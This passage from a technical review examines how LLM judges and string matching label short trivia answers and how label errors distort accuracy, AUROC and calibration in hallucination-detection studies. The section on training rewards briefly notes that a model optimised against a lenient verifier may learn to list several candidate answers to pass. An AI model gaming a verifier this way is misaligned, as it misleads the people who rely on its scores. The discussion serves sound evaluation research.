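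Order matters less when the judge grades only one answer, because it cannot favour whichever reply comes first. However, a prompt with lettered grades is a multiple-choice question, and language models can be sensitive to the order of the options. Researchers can check for this by reordering the grades and judging a sample again. They can do the same with a list of reference answers.

### Judges as training rewards

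Reinforcement learning involves the same trade-off as choosing between string matching and a judge. A verifier, which can be a set of rules or a model, checks each answer, and the model being trained receives a reward if the answer passes.

Rules work best when equivalent answers follow a clear system. In mathematics, a program can recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal, and Chandak and colleagues used such a program as the ground truth. No comparable set of rules covers all the names and descriptions that could answer a trivia question.

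Wrong acceptances do more damage in training than in a one-off test, because training makes any rewarded behaviour more common. A judge that labels ordinary answers well could therefore still be a poor source of rewards. If the verifier accepts answers that list several candidates, the model may learn to list them more often. If the first stage is a substring match, it could accept these answers without the judge ever seeing them. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether vague or multiple answers could fool their judges, and they warn that stronger judges may be necessary once models are optimised to pass.

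### Choosing a judge

Results from Chandak and colleagues suggest that a small, recent model can judge well enough if it is given the reference answer. Larger models still have an advantage when the comparison depends on knowing an obscure alias. This was one reason Gekhman and colleagues chose a 14-billion-parameter judge to grade models with seven to nine billion parameters.

They also wanted a judge from a different family. This is a sensible precaution against favouritism and shared mistakes, but it doesn't make the judge fully independent, because different companies train their models on much of the same text. The best choice is the model that performs best on a human-labelled sample from the remainder, which may not be the one that scores highest on general tests.

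Cost is rarely a reason to choose a weak judge. When Chandak and colleagues evaluated 17 models, judging the answers added little to the cost of generating them.

Another option is to have several judges vote. Suppose that three judges each mislabel 15% of the remainder and that their errors are independent. A majority vote is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, which happens with probability

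3(0.15)² − 2(0.15)³ = 0.061

or about 6% of the time. Real judges are likely to struggle with the same answers. Suppose instead that all three fail on the same 10% of the remainder and make independent errors on the rest, so that each still has a total error rate of 15%. The vote is then wrong 10.8% of the time. Most of the benefit has gone, although the individual judges are as accurate as before.

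Running the same judge three times helps even less, because it only reduces random variation. If the model does not recognise an alias, it will probably reject the answer every time. Disagreement between different judges can still help identify doubtful answers that a person should check. Some unanimous verdicts need checking too, since the judges may all have made the same mistake.

### Invalid verdicts

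A judge may also give no usable verdict because it reaches its output limit before finishing its reasoning. Raising the limit helps, and a fixed output format prevents some other invalid replies. The format should be strict enough that the program does not read "Yes, this is incorrect" as an acceptance because it begins with "Yes".

Researchers can calculate how much unlabelled answers could affect the result. For Mistral's test answers in the study by Derogar Odolou and colleagues, the truthful share would be 68.3% if all 177 unlabelled answers were false and 70.0% if all were true. This range is small, but it could change the ranking of two models with close scores. It also does not account for mistakes in the existing labels.

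### Getting the same labels again

A judge can give the same label every time and still be wrong. Dassen and colleagues ran their judge at several temperatures and found that the labels varied by less than 1.5%. Yet its average kappa with people was only 0.68, so many of its disagreements with them were probably stable too.

Chandak and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero. This removes most of the randomness, although small differences in software or hardware can still occasionally change an output. A study's results can also change if the model itself changes.

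That is a particular risk with hosted judges, which run on a company's servers, because the company can withdraw the model or update it, sometimes without changing its name. In the example with 1,000 answers, suppose an update raises the number of correct answers that the judge accepts in the remainder from 74 to 81. Reported accuracy would rise by 0.7 percentage points, even though the answering model had not changed. If researchers had graded one model before the update and another after it, they could mistake the effect of the update for a difference between the models.

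An open-weight judge avoids the problem because researchers can keep a copy and run it again. Chandak and colleagues note that such models are now good enough for this kind of grading, whereas earlier studies often had to use hosted ones. A study that uses a hosted judge should record the exact model version, date, prompt and settings, and save the judge's full replies. If the judge changes partway through, it is safest to use the new version to grade the saved answers from every model, including those the old version already graded.

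## Partial, hedged and refused answers

Some answers are hard to label even when their meaning is clear. For example, a model might answer "Germany" when asked where Albert Einstein was born, which is true but leaves out the city given in the reference answer, "Ulm". A better judge can't solve this, because the researchers have to decide how much detail a correct answer needs.

### Five kinds of answer

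Five kinds of answer cause most of the trouble:

- A less specific answer gives less detail than the reference, such as "Germany" for "Ulm".
- A more specific answer gives extra detail, such as the street in Ulm.
- A partial answer covers only some of what the question asked for, such as the place but not the date.
- A hedged answer expresses doubt or offers several candidates.
- A refusal gives no answer.

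Two published judge prompts have different rules for partial, hedged and refused answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. Its judge grades each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. The answer-matching prompt of Chandak and colleagues allows only "match" or "no match". The verdicts below follow from the written rules, which a real judge may misapply.

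| Kind | Invented reply | Substring match | SimpleQA rules | Answer-matching rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less specific | Germany | Fails | Not attempted | No match |
| More specific | A house on Bahnhofstrasse in Ulm | Passes | Correct | Match |
| Partial (reference "14 March 1879 in Ulm") | Ulm | Fails | Incorrect | No match |
| Hedge with one candidate | Probably Ulm, but I'm not certain | Passes | Correct | Match |
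| Hedge with several candidates | Ulm or Munich | Passes | Incorrect | No clear rule |
| Refusal | I don't know. | Fails | Not attempted | No match |

The less specific answer, "Germany", fails the string match, and neither judge accepts it. With only two labels, it gets the same label as the false answer "France", even though it is true.

A more specific answer passes the string match if it repeats the reference. If the reference is "Germany" and the model replies "Ulm", the match fails and the answer goes to the judge, which has to connect Ulm with Germany to label it correctly. The hybrid works as intended here, but less well when the extra detail is false. If the reference is "Ulm", the answer "Ulm, in Austria" passes the string match and never reaches the judge, even if the judge would have caught the mistake.

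A partial answer fails string matching because it does not contain the whole reference. However, if a question asks for a date and a place and the dataset lists them as separate references, the program treats them as alternatives and accepts an answer that gives only one.

Substring matching treats the two hedges alike, because both contain "Ulm". Under SimpleQA's rules they get different grades.

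### SimpleQA's three grades

SimpleQA grades an answer as correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. An answer that contradicts the reference is incorrect, even if it hedges. An answer that neither fully contains the reference nor contradicts it is graded as not attempted.

The grading prompt illustrates these rules with a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. These are shortened versions of some of its examples:

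| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure | Correct |
| Either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | Incorrect |
| Malia | Incorrect |
| One is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other | Not attempted |
| I don't know their names, but he has three children | Incorrect |
| I can't answer without searching, but he has two children | Not attempted |

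Doubt alone doesn't make an answer incorrect, but a refusal can be incorrect if it includes a false claim. The answer "Malia" does not contradict the reference answer "Malia and Sasha", so by the definitions it should count as not attempted. Wei and colleagues presumably treat it as a claim that Malia is the only child, which would make it incorrect.

The prompt has a separate rule for numbers. If the reference is "120k", then "115k" and "124k" are correct and "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted. Adding "around" therefore keeps a wrong number from being marked incorrect, although a wrong name is still marked incorrect after "it may be the case that". The prompt is also inconsistent, because it requires numbers to be right to the last significant figure but accepts "1.75" for a height of 1.73 metres.

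Wei and colleagues did not formally study their judge's accuracy. They read 100 answers with each of the three grades and disagreed with the judge on two of the 300. But in another check, a person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the judge marked 56 of the answers incorrect. A review found that 15 of the 56 were correct, so more than a quarter of the "incorrect" labels were wrong. Of the other 41, seven were partial answers, such as a year when the question asked for the month and year.

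Later studies have reused the three grades but changed the rules:

- *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) grades a list of guesses as not attempted, so that a model gains nothing by naming several candidates. Its judge also ignores any text that does not directly answer the question.
- *Cortex* (2026) grades an incomplete answer as incorrect, but one too vague to make a factual claim as not attempted. "Germany" is incomplete but does make a claim, so it would probably count as incorrect.
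- *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells the judge to ignore expressions of doubt and to treat even a random guess as an attempt. This makes sense if researchers want to compare how confident an answer sounds with whether it is right.
- *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) renames the third grade "abstention" and marks unfilled placeholders as incorrect.

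A "not attempted" rate can measure different things in different papers. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), the "not attempted" grade also includes answers that the judge failed to grade, so the rate mixes the judge's failures with the answering model's refusals.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) avoids that confusion with a fourth label, "unknown", for cases where the judge can't tell whether the answer agrees with the reference. The paper reports that adding the label made the judge more accurate.

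### Hedges that never reach the judge

In a hybrid pipeline with substring matching, the judge's rule on hedges applies only to hedges that don't contain the reference. One SimpleQA question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the reference is "Wout Weghorst". Wei and colleagues grade "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" as incorrect, but the string match accepts it before it reaches the judge.

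Small differences in wording can decide which replies the judge sees. If the reference is "Malia and Sasha", the string match accepts a reply that offers three different pairs of names, one of which is "Malia and Sasha". It does not accept "Malia, Sasha, and Susan", which lacks that exact phrase, so this reply goes to the judge, which should reject it. Both replies are incorrect under SimpleQA's rules, but the pipeline labels the first correct.

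The same kind of reply can therefore receive three different labels. "Ulm or Munich" is incorrect under the original SimpleQA rules, not attempted under those of *SimpleQA Verified*, and correct in a hybrid pipeline that accepts any substring match before using either judge prompt. If 30 of 1,000 answers were like this, the hybrid's accuracy would be 3 percentage points higher than under the judge's rules.

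Requiring an exact match prevents string matching from accepting hedged answers, because an answer identical to the reference contains no hedge. All hedged answers then go to the judge. Under SimpleQA's rules, the judge should accept a hedged answer that gives only one candidate, if that candidate is correct.

### How much detail an answer needs

Under Chandak and colleagues' rule, an answer must cover everything in the reference, but it can add detail or further correct answers. The answer "Labrador" therefore matches the reference "dog", but the answer "dog" is too general to match the reference "Labrador".

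This rule can be too strict when the reference contains more than the question asked for. Wei and colleagues instead require only the detail that the question asks for. When the question is which city OpenAI has its headquarters in, they accept "San Francisco" although the reference is "San Francisco, California". Chandak and colleagues tell their judge to consider the context of the question, so it might accept "San Francisco" too, but it would reject that answer if it applied their rule literally.

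Question writers can prevent some of these problems. The answer to "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" could be "Chicago" or the name of a law firm, so Wei and colleagues required their writers to specify "which city" or "which company". Researchers using an older dataset usually have to use its questions as written.

Another approach is to score answers at several levels of detail. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, use the example of where the Guildhall School of Music and Drama has its headquarters. The most specific reference is "Barbican Centre", followed by "London" and then "UK". A program finds the most specific level i that the answer matches and gives two scores:

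- Accuracy is 1 if the answer matches at any level and 0 otherwise.
- Informativeness is exp(−λ(i − 1)), or 0 if nothing matches.

The constant λ sets how quickly the credit falls. With λ = 0.5, "Barbican Centre" scores 1 for informativeness, "London" scores 0.61 and "UK" scores 0.37. "I don't know" scores 0 for informativeness and does not count towards accuracy.

Yona and colleagues created the extra references by looking up each answer in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and having a language model write less specific versions. This gave an average of 2.9 reference answers for each of 12,452 questions. They checked 358 of these references by hand and found no factual errors, though a few were too vague to be useful, such as "a music label" for a question about which music label represented a singer.

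When Google's PaLM 2-L answered the questions in the usual way, 49.5% of its answers matched the original reference, and another 5.6% matched only a less specific one. Accepting less specific matches added little because models tend to give specific answers even when they don't know the details. For example, when asked when Mark Bils was born, ChatGPT gave three different dates, all wrong but all in the correct year, 1958.

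Yona and colleagues then sampled several answers to each question and had a model state what they had in common, which in this case would be "1958". This method's accuracy was nearly 20 points higher when matches to less specific reference answers counted as correct. Ordinary scoring would have marked those true answers wrong.

One objection is that vague answers are easier to guess. Yona and colleagues point out that a model could guess "Russia" as someone's birthplace just because the name sounds Russian. That guess gets the same accuracy score as the right city, so accuracy is only meaningful alongside the informativeness score.

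A hybrid pipeline can use these levels of specificity if it keeps a separate list of references for each one. If "London" and "UK" were instead added to the ordinary aliases, answers matching them would get full credit. The program must also search the most specific list first, because "the Barbican in London" contains references from two levels.

### Three ways to treat refusals

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which tests hallucination detectors, uses a judge that labels each answer correct, incorrect or "refuse". It then counts refusals as hallucinations, along with incorrect answers. The human labels follow the same rule, so comparing them with the judge's labels cannot show whether counting refusals this way was a good choice.

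Derogar Odolou and colleagues excluded refusals, which had little effect because they made up only about 1–2% of each model's TriviaQA test answers.

*Grad Detect* puts refusals in a separate "Did Not Answer" class, along with replies that express uncertainty without committing to an answer and replies with no real content. Researchers can then test separately whether a detector recognises wrong answers and missing ones.

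Suppose models A and B are each asked 1,000 questions. Model A gets 630 right and 270 wrong, and refuses to answer 100. Model B never refuses, and gets 660 right and 340 wrong. Assume all the labels are accurate.

| Treatment of refusals | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as incorrect | 63% accuracy | 66% accuracy |
| Excluded | 70% accuracy | 66% accuracy |
| Separate class | 63% correct, 27% incorrect, 10% refused | 66% correct, 34% incorrect |

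Excluding refusals raises model A's accuracy by 7 points and puts it ahead of model B. If refusals counted as truthful, as they do in TruthfulQA, model A would score 73%.

The same reversal happened with real models in 2024. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. But Claude did not attempt 35% of the questions, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. Among the questions each model attempted, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o about 39%.

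Excluding refusals also means the two models are scored on different sets of questions, so a model that refuses the hardest ones will look better. Researchers can check for this by comparing the models only on the questions both answered.

### How refusals change a detector's score

Refusals are often easy to recognise, so counting them as incorrect can make a poor detector look useful. Suppose a detector ranks all 100 of model A's refusals as more suspect than any other reply, but can only guess which of the other answers are wrong. If the researchers exclude refusals, its AUROC is 0.5. If they count refusals as incorrect, there are 370 "incorrect" replies, and the AUROC becomes

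(270 × 0.5 + 100 × 1) / 370 = 0.64

The detector still can't tell a false answer from a true one.

The opposite effect is also possible. Some detectors use the probabilities of the words in a reply, and a model may give a stock phrase such as "I don't know" a very high probability. If the detector ranks every refusal as less suspect than any correct answer, the 1 in the formula becomes 0.

| Detector | Refusals excluded | Refusals counted as incorrect |
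|---|---|---|
| Guesses on answers, ranks refusals as most suspect | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Good on answers, ranks refusals as most suspect | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Good on answers, ranks refusals as least suspect | 0.80 | 0.58 |

*Grad Detect* supports the idea that refusals are easier to recognise than wrong answers. It uses gradients, which measure how changes to a model's weights would affect its output. Across 11 models and four datasets, its AUROC was 0.97–0.99 for telling answers from non-answers, but 0.78–0.86 for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

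The researchers trained separate classifiers to recognise non-answers and to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so the results don't show how a detector of wrong answers would rank refusals. For Qwen2.5-3B on TriviaQA, accuracy was 98.2% on the first task and 76.2% on the second. The researchers balanced the classes, so combining these abilities should give a three-way accuracy of about 83%, but the paper reports 75.1%. The combined classifier was therefore probably worse at one or both tasks than the separate classifiers.

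A probe trained with refusals labelled "incorrect" can have the same problem. It may learn to predict refusals, which raises its score on test data labelled the same way but does not help it detect confident false answers.

### Two labels or more

The main argument for using only two labels is simplicity, since AUROC and most probes need two classes. Counting a refusal as a failure is also reasonable when the aim is to measure how many questions a model can answer, because a refusal gives nothing to someone who needs an answer. This also stops a model from raising its accuracy by refusing difficult questions.

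Extra grades create new borderline cases. A judge using SimpleQA's prompt has to distinguish "Malia" from "One is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other", although both give the same name. With only two labels, the judge doesn't have to distinguish them, because neither counts as correct.

The argument for a third class is that a wrong answer can do more harm than an admission of ignorance. If both score zero, a model can never lose by guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) therefore penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Wei and colleagues describe a simple version of this, in which a correct answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −p. If a model has a probability q of being right, its expected score from answering is q − (1 − q)p, so answering pays only when

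q > p / (1 + p)

With p = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure, and with p = 9, only if it is more than 90% sure. In the example above, model B has the higher total when p is below about 0.43, and model A does when p is above that. The ranking depends on how harmful the researchers consider a wrong answer.

Wei and colleagues also report an F-score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones. For c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n not attempted, it is 2c / (2c + 2i + n). They warn that it rewards guessing whenever a model is at least 50% sure. Their formula implies a lower threshold, because a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. If a model's F-score is 0.40, any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right raises its expected score.

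Partial credit keeps even more information, but researchers have to choose how much each kind of answer is worth and set a cut-off to turn the scores into labels for AUROC. A practical solution is to record the detailed grade for every answer and convert the grades to binary labels only when an analysis needs them. They can then calculate results with refusals excluded and with refusals counted as incorrect, without rerunning the judge.

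## What label errors do to reported results

### The same answers labelled twice

The most direct test of hybrid labelling is Estienne and colleagues' comparison with human labels. The hybrid labels overstated every model's error rate, but by very different amounts.

| Model | Error rate, hybrid labels | Error rate, human labels | Gap in points | Share of "incorrect" labels that were wrong, at least |
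|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 4.4% | 3.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.4% | 2.2 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 13.8% | 11.9% | 1.9 | 14% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 24.6% | 20.9% | 3.7 | 15% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.7% | 25.1% | 2.6 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 33.6% | 30.3% | 3.3 | 10% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 36.9% | 23.7% | 13.2 | 36% |

The last column follows from the two error rates. For Ministral, the pipeline labelled 168 of the 455 answers incorrect and people labelled 108 incorrect, so the pipeline must have rejected at least 60 correct answers. It rejected more than 60 if it also accepted some incorrect ones, but the published figures show only the net difference.

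Six of the gaps are between 2 and 4 points, which would matter little if every model had the same one. Ministral's gap is much larger and changes the ranking, moving it from last of the seven models under hybrid labels to above both Qwen models under human labels. It goes from 42 questions behind Qwen3.5 9B to about six ahead, a lead too small to show which of the two is better.

The prompt also affected the labelling error. The figures in the table come from a prompt that asked for only the answer. When the prompt also asked for a probability, Ministral's error rate fell from 36.9% to 31.2% under hybrid labels, but only from 23.7% to 23.1% under human labels. A researcher with only the hybrid labels would have concluded that asking for a probability made the model much more accurate.

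The study also compared three ways of getting a confidence score from a model. Sequence probability is the probability the model assigned to its whole answer. The "Is True" score comes from asking the model whether its answer is correct. The stated probability is the number the model gave when asked for a probability. Each cell below gives the AUROC under hybrid labels, then under human labels.

| Model | Sequence probability | "Is True" | Stated probability |
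|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.911, 0.923 | 0.871, 0.889 | 0.755, 0.756 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.864, 0.880 | 0.807, 0.895 | 0.651, 0.658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.875, 0.891 | 0.820, 0.881 | 0.791, 0.853 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.687, 0.729 | 0.597, 0.700 | 0.686, 0.780 |

For all seven models and all three methods, the AUROC is closer to 0.5 under hybrid labels than under human labels. The best method also changes for two models. For Ministral, the best method is sequence probability under hybrid labels but "Is True" under human labels. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, sequence probability and stated probability are almost tied under hybrid labels, but stated probability is clearly better under human labels.

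The change for Gemini is weaker evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only about 20 wrong answers by human judgement, so its AUROC is imprecise. The stated probabilities also come from a separate prompt that produced different answers, and Estienne and colleagues warn that comparing AUROC across different sets of answers is like comparing it across two datasets. The comparison for Ministral does not have this problem, because sequence probability and "Is True" scored the same answers.

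Any false matches among the 256 unreviewed questions count as correct under both sets of labels. Correcting them would raise the error rates under the human labels and shrink the gaps. If Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had five false matches among those questions, its gap would fall from nine answers to four. The same number of corrections would only reduce Ministral's gap from 60 answers to 55.

### Equally good models with different scores

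A labelling error distorts a comparison most when it affects one model more than another, as the earlier example with 1,000 answers illustrates.

Suppose a second model also gets 700 right but gives wordier answers, so exact matching accepts only 60% of its correct answers instead of 85%. The other rates stay the same.

| | First model | Wordier model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70.0% | 70.0% |
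| Correct answers accepted by the string match | 595 | 420 |
| Correct answers accepted by the judge | 84 | 224 |
| Incorrect answers accepted by either | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| Reported accuracy | 70.0% | 66.5% |

The judge recovers most of the answers that the string match misses, but it rejects 20% of the correct answers it receives, and it receives 280 from the wordier model instead of 105. If p is the true accuracy, s₁ and s₂ are the shares of correct answers that the string match accepts for the two models, and a is the share of the remaining correct answers that the judge accepts, the false gap is

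p(s₁ − s₂)(1 − a)

or 0.70 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 3.5 points here. With a judge that accepted 95% of the correct answers, the gap would be 0.9 points. The wordier model would need a true accuracy of about 74% to tie with the first model in the original pipeline.

If the labelling had the same sensitivity and false-acceptance rate for both models, label errors would not change their ranking. The reported gap would be the true gap multiplied by the sensitivity minus the false-acceptance rate. In the example this is 0.97 − 0.069, or 0.90, so a true difference of 10 points would be reported as 9.

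Wordiness can also raise a model's score if the pipeline uses a substring match, which accepts long answers more often, whether they are right or wrong. The same style can therefore lower a model's score in one pipeline and raise it in another.

Asking more questions does not remove the bias. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 70% is about 1.4 points, and with 10,000 it is about 0.5. The false gap of 3.5 points stays the same, so a larger study would make the wrong ranking look more certain. An ordinary confidence interval reflects only the random selection of questions and is calculated as if every label were right.

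The same problem affects comparisons between two versions of one model. Fine-tuning often changes how a model words its answers, and if the new wording matches the references more often, measured accuracy can rise without any gain in knowledge.

### Random errors pull AUROC towards 0.5

AUROC compares a random answer labelled incorrect with a random answer labelled correct. Let c be the share of "correct" labels that are wrong and d the share of "incorrect" labels that are wrong. Suppose also that the errors are random, in the sense that mislabelled answers have the same spread of detector scores as other answers of their true kind. If A is the AUROC with perfect labels, there are three cases:

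- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − c)(1 − d). The detector ranks the pair as the labels say it should with probability A.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability cd. The pair is the wrong way round, so the probability is 1 − A.
- One label is wrong. The pair then contains two correct answers or two incorrect ones, and the probability is 0.5.

Adding these up and simplifying gives

reported AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − c − d)(A − 0.5)

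so the distance from 0.5 shrinks by the factor 1 − c − d. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) states the equivalent result for the losses used to train classifiers. The underlying model of label noise treats each labelled group as a mixture of the two true groups, and *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) cites Menon and colleagues (2015) among its sources.

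In the example with 1,000 answers, 3.0% of the "correct" labels and 7.0% of the "incorrect" ones are wrong, so the factor is 0.90. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 would have a reported AUROC of about 0.815.

*Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) defines the rates c and d as the probabilities that the true label differs from the observed one, given the observed label. They therefore depend on how many answers are correct and how many are incorrect, and they are not the pipeline's sensitivity and false-acceptance rate. The table shows the same pipeline and detector applied to models of different accuracy.

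| True accuracy | Wrong among "correct" labels | Wrong among "incorrect" labels | Factor | True AUROC | Reported AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9.6% | 2.1% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.809 |
| 70% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.815 |
| 90% | 0.8% | 22.5% | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.769 |

Only the mix of answers has changed in the last row, but a researcher could easily read it as evidence that the detector works less well on stronger models. This is a particular risk now that the best models get most trivia questions right.

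Random errors shrink every score by the same factor, so detectors tested on the same labelled answers keep their order, apart from chance variation, but the differences between them become smaller and harder to detect. Even a perfect detector would have an expected score of only 1 − (c + d)/2, or 0.95 in the example with 70% accuracy.

That limit can be used to check whether the errors are random. At least 36% of Ministral's "incorrect" labels were wrong, so if the errors were random, a perfect detector should have an AUROC of no more than about 0.82 on the hybrid labels. Sequence probability scored 0.864. Chance could explain a small excess over the limit, but sequence probability scored only 0.880 under human labels, and random errors would have reduced that to 0.74 or less.

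Comparing the two methods also suggests that the label errors were not random. Sequence probability and "Is True" used the same answers and labels, so random errors would have shrunk both distances from 0.5 by the same factor. The distance fell by only 4% for sequence probability but by 22% for "Is True". Most likely, the pipeline tended to reject correct answers to which Ministral had given a low probability. A detector based on that probability ranks those answers as suspect, and this is scored as a success because they are wrongly labelled incorrect.

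### Calibration

Calibration measures whether, for example, answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the level of the scores, so an overstated error rate affects it directly.

Estienne and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Ministral's accuracy was 76% under human labels but 63% under hybrid labels. Switching from human to hybrid labels reduced the calibration error of sequence probability from 0.306 to 0.174 and raised that of "Is True" from 0.063 to 0.188. These figures are consistent with an average confidence of about 0.46 for sequence probability and 0.82 for "Is True", so hybrid labels made the underconfident method look better and the slightly overconfident one look worse.

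Label errors can distort a measure even more if it penalises confident mistakes. The strictest version of the measure that Estienne and colleagues propose gives an answer with 99% confidence a penalty of 0.01 if it is correct and 4.62 if it is incorrect. A few confident, correct answers labelled incorrect can therefore dominate the average. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, sequence probability had a lower penalty than stated probability under hybrid labels (0.329 against 0.465), but a higher one under human labels (0.278 against 0.185).

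### When the errors and the score share a cause

Label errors can also raise a detector's score. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) argues that any bias shared by the labels and the detector shifts AUROC systematically, instead of just adding noise. Its main example is answer length. If the labelling method marks long answers wrong too often, and the detector also rates long answers as more likely to be wrong, the two will agree because of length rather than correctness.

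Suppose a model gives 700 correct and 300 incorrect answers, and half of each kind are long. A detector that ranks long answers as more likely to be wrong has an AUROC of 0.5, because length is unrelated to correctness here. Now suppose the pipeline marks 20% of the long correct answers as incorrect and labels every other answer correctly.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, labelled correct | 350 | 280 |
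| Correct, labelled incorrect | 0 | 70 |
| Incorrect, labelled incorrect | 150 | 150 |

Long answers now make up 59% of answers labelled incorrect but 44% of those labelled correct. With ties counted as half, the detector's AUROC becomes 0.575, although its scores still carry no information about which answers are false.

The bias can also go the other way. If the pipeline instead accepted every correct answer and 20% of the long incorrect ones, as a loose substring match might, the same detector would score 0.46. The effect of a labelling method on a detector's score therefore can't be predicted from the method's error rate alone.

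Length could also explain the Ministral result. Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer, so longer answers usually score lower. "Is True" has no direct link with length. If the correct answers that the pipeline rejected were long, this would explain why sequence probability lost so little. But unusual wording would have much the same effect, and the study does not report the length of the rejected answers.

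Length is the easiest shared cause to check because it only requires counting words. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* hypothesises that vocabulary and writing style could have a similar effect when a judge provides the labels and the model states its own confidence. This is plausible because a judge and an answering model trained on similar text may both rate answers written in a certain way as more likely to be correct. Such an effect would be much harder to detect than one caused by length.

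### Word-overlap labels and inflated detectors

*The Illusion of Progress* shows how much the choice of labels can matter. The researchers tested six hallucination detectors on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to questions from the TriviaQA, NQ-Open (a version of Natural Questions) and SQuAD datasets. They labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and calculated each detector's AUROC with each set of labels.

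ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. The researchers counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L F1 score was at least 0.3. If an n-word answer contains the whole r-word reference, its score is 2r/(r + n). A correct answer that contains a two-word reference therefore fails if it is longer than 11 words. The researchers found that answers of more than 100 tokens always fell below the threshold, whether or not they were true.

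AUROC was lower under the judge's labels in 28 of the 36 combinations of detector, model and dataset. These are the results for Mistral on NQ-Open:

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

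Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question several times, moves from fourth place to first. Perplexity, which is high when the model gave its own words a low probability, falls from third to fifth.

The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop for perplexity, from 0.852 to 0.584. This percentage is the fall divided by the lower score. The usual method is to divide by the starting score, here the ROUGE-L score of 0.852, which gives 31%. The paper uses the usual method in another table, so it reports the same average fall for eRank on Llama as 20.2% in one place and 16.7% in another.

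Percentage changes in AUROC are hard to interpret because guessing scores 0.5, not 0. Perplexity's lead over guessing fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three-quarters.

Some detectors scored higher when the judge, rather than word overlap, supplied the labels. On Llama's TriviaQA answers, the score for perplexity rose from 0.733 to 0.789 and the score for semantic entropy from 0.769 to 0.832. Word-overlap labels can therefore understate a detector's performance as well as overstate it.

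Answer length explains part of the pattern. Eigenscore and eRank measure how varied a model's internal activations are, and for Mistral their correlations with answer length were 0.89 and 0.80. The AUROC of both methods fell sharply under the judge's labels. But perplexity on Llama's answers had a correlation of 0.84 with length, and its average AUROC across the three datasets rose slightly under the judge's labels, from 0.715 to 0.725. A strong correlation with length is a warning sign, but it doesn't show how much label errors inflated a particular score.

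In a further experiment, the researchers lengthened Mistral's answers without adding information by repeating their sentences. AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 with no repetition to 0.964 with four repetitions, and it also rose on the other two datasets. Repeating a sentence cannot make a false answer easier to recognise as false, so the gain must come from the effect of length on the labels, the detector or both. The paper does not name the detector, but the scores without repetition on NQ-Open and TriviaQA match those of perplexity.

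Judge labels do not remove the link with length. When the prompt included five example answers, ranking questions by the average length of ten sampled answers gave an average AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral under the judge's labels, compared with 0.747 for Llama and 0.694 for Mistral using Eigenscore. Models may write more when they are wrong, or the judge may be too strict with long answers. The published results cannot separate the two explanations.

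The evidence for the judge comes from 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, which three annotators labelled. The annotators agreed with only 40% of the hallucination labels from ROUGE-L, compared with 74% of those from the judge. But the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed. These are harder to label than typical answers, so neither figure estimates how often the method errs on the full dataset. The sample shows that the annotators mostly sided with the judge when the methods disagreed.

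The paper's text also says that the judge found more hallucinations than ROUGE-L did, but its table gives both methods the same recall, 0.957. The judge's advantage in this sample was fewer false alarms.

These results are a strong argument against labelling short answers by word overlap, but they give little evidence of how large the error is in a hybrid pipeline. Estienne and colleagues found that AUROC changed by at most 0.103 between hybrid and human labels, compared with 0.268 here. Hybrid labels moved every score closer to 0.5, while ROUGE-L labels mostly moved scores away from it.

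### A detector that kept its lead

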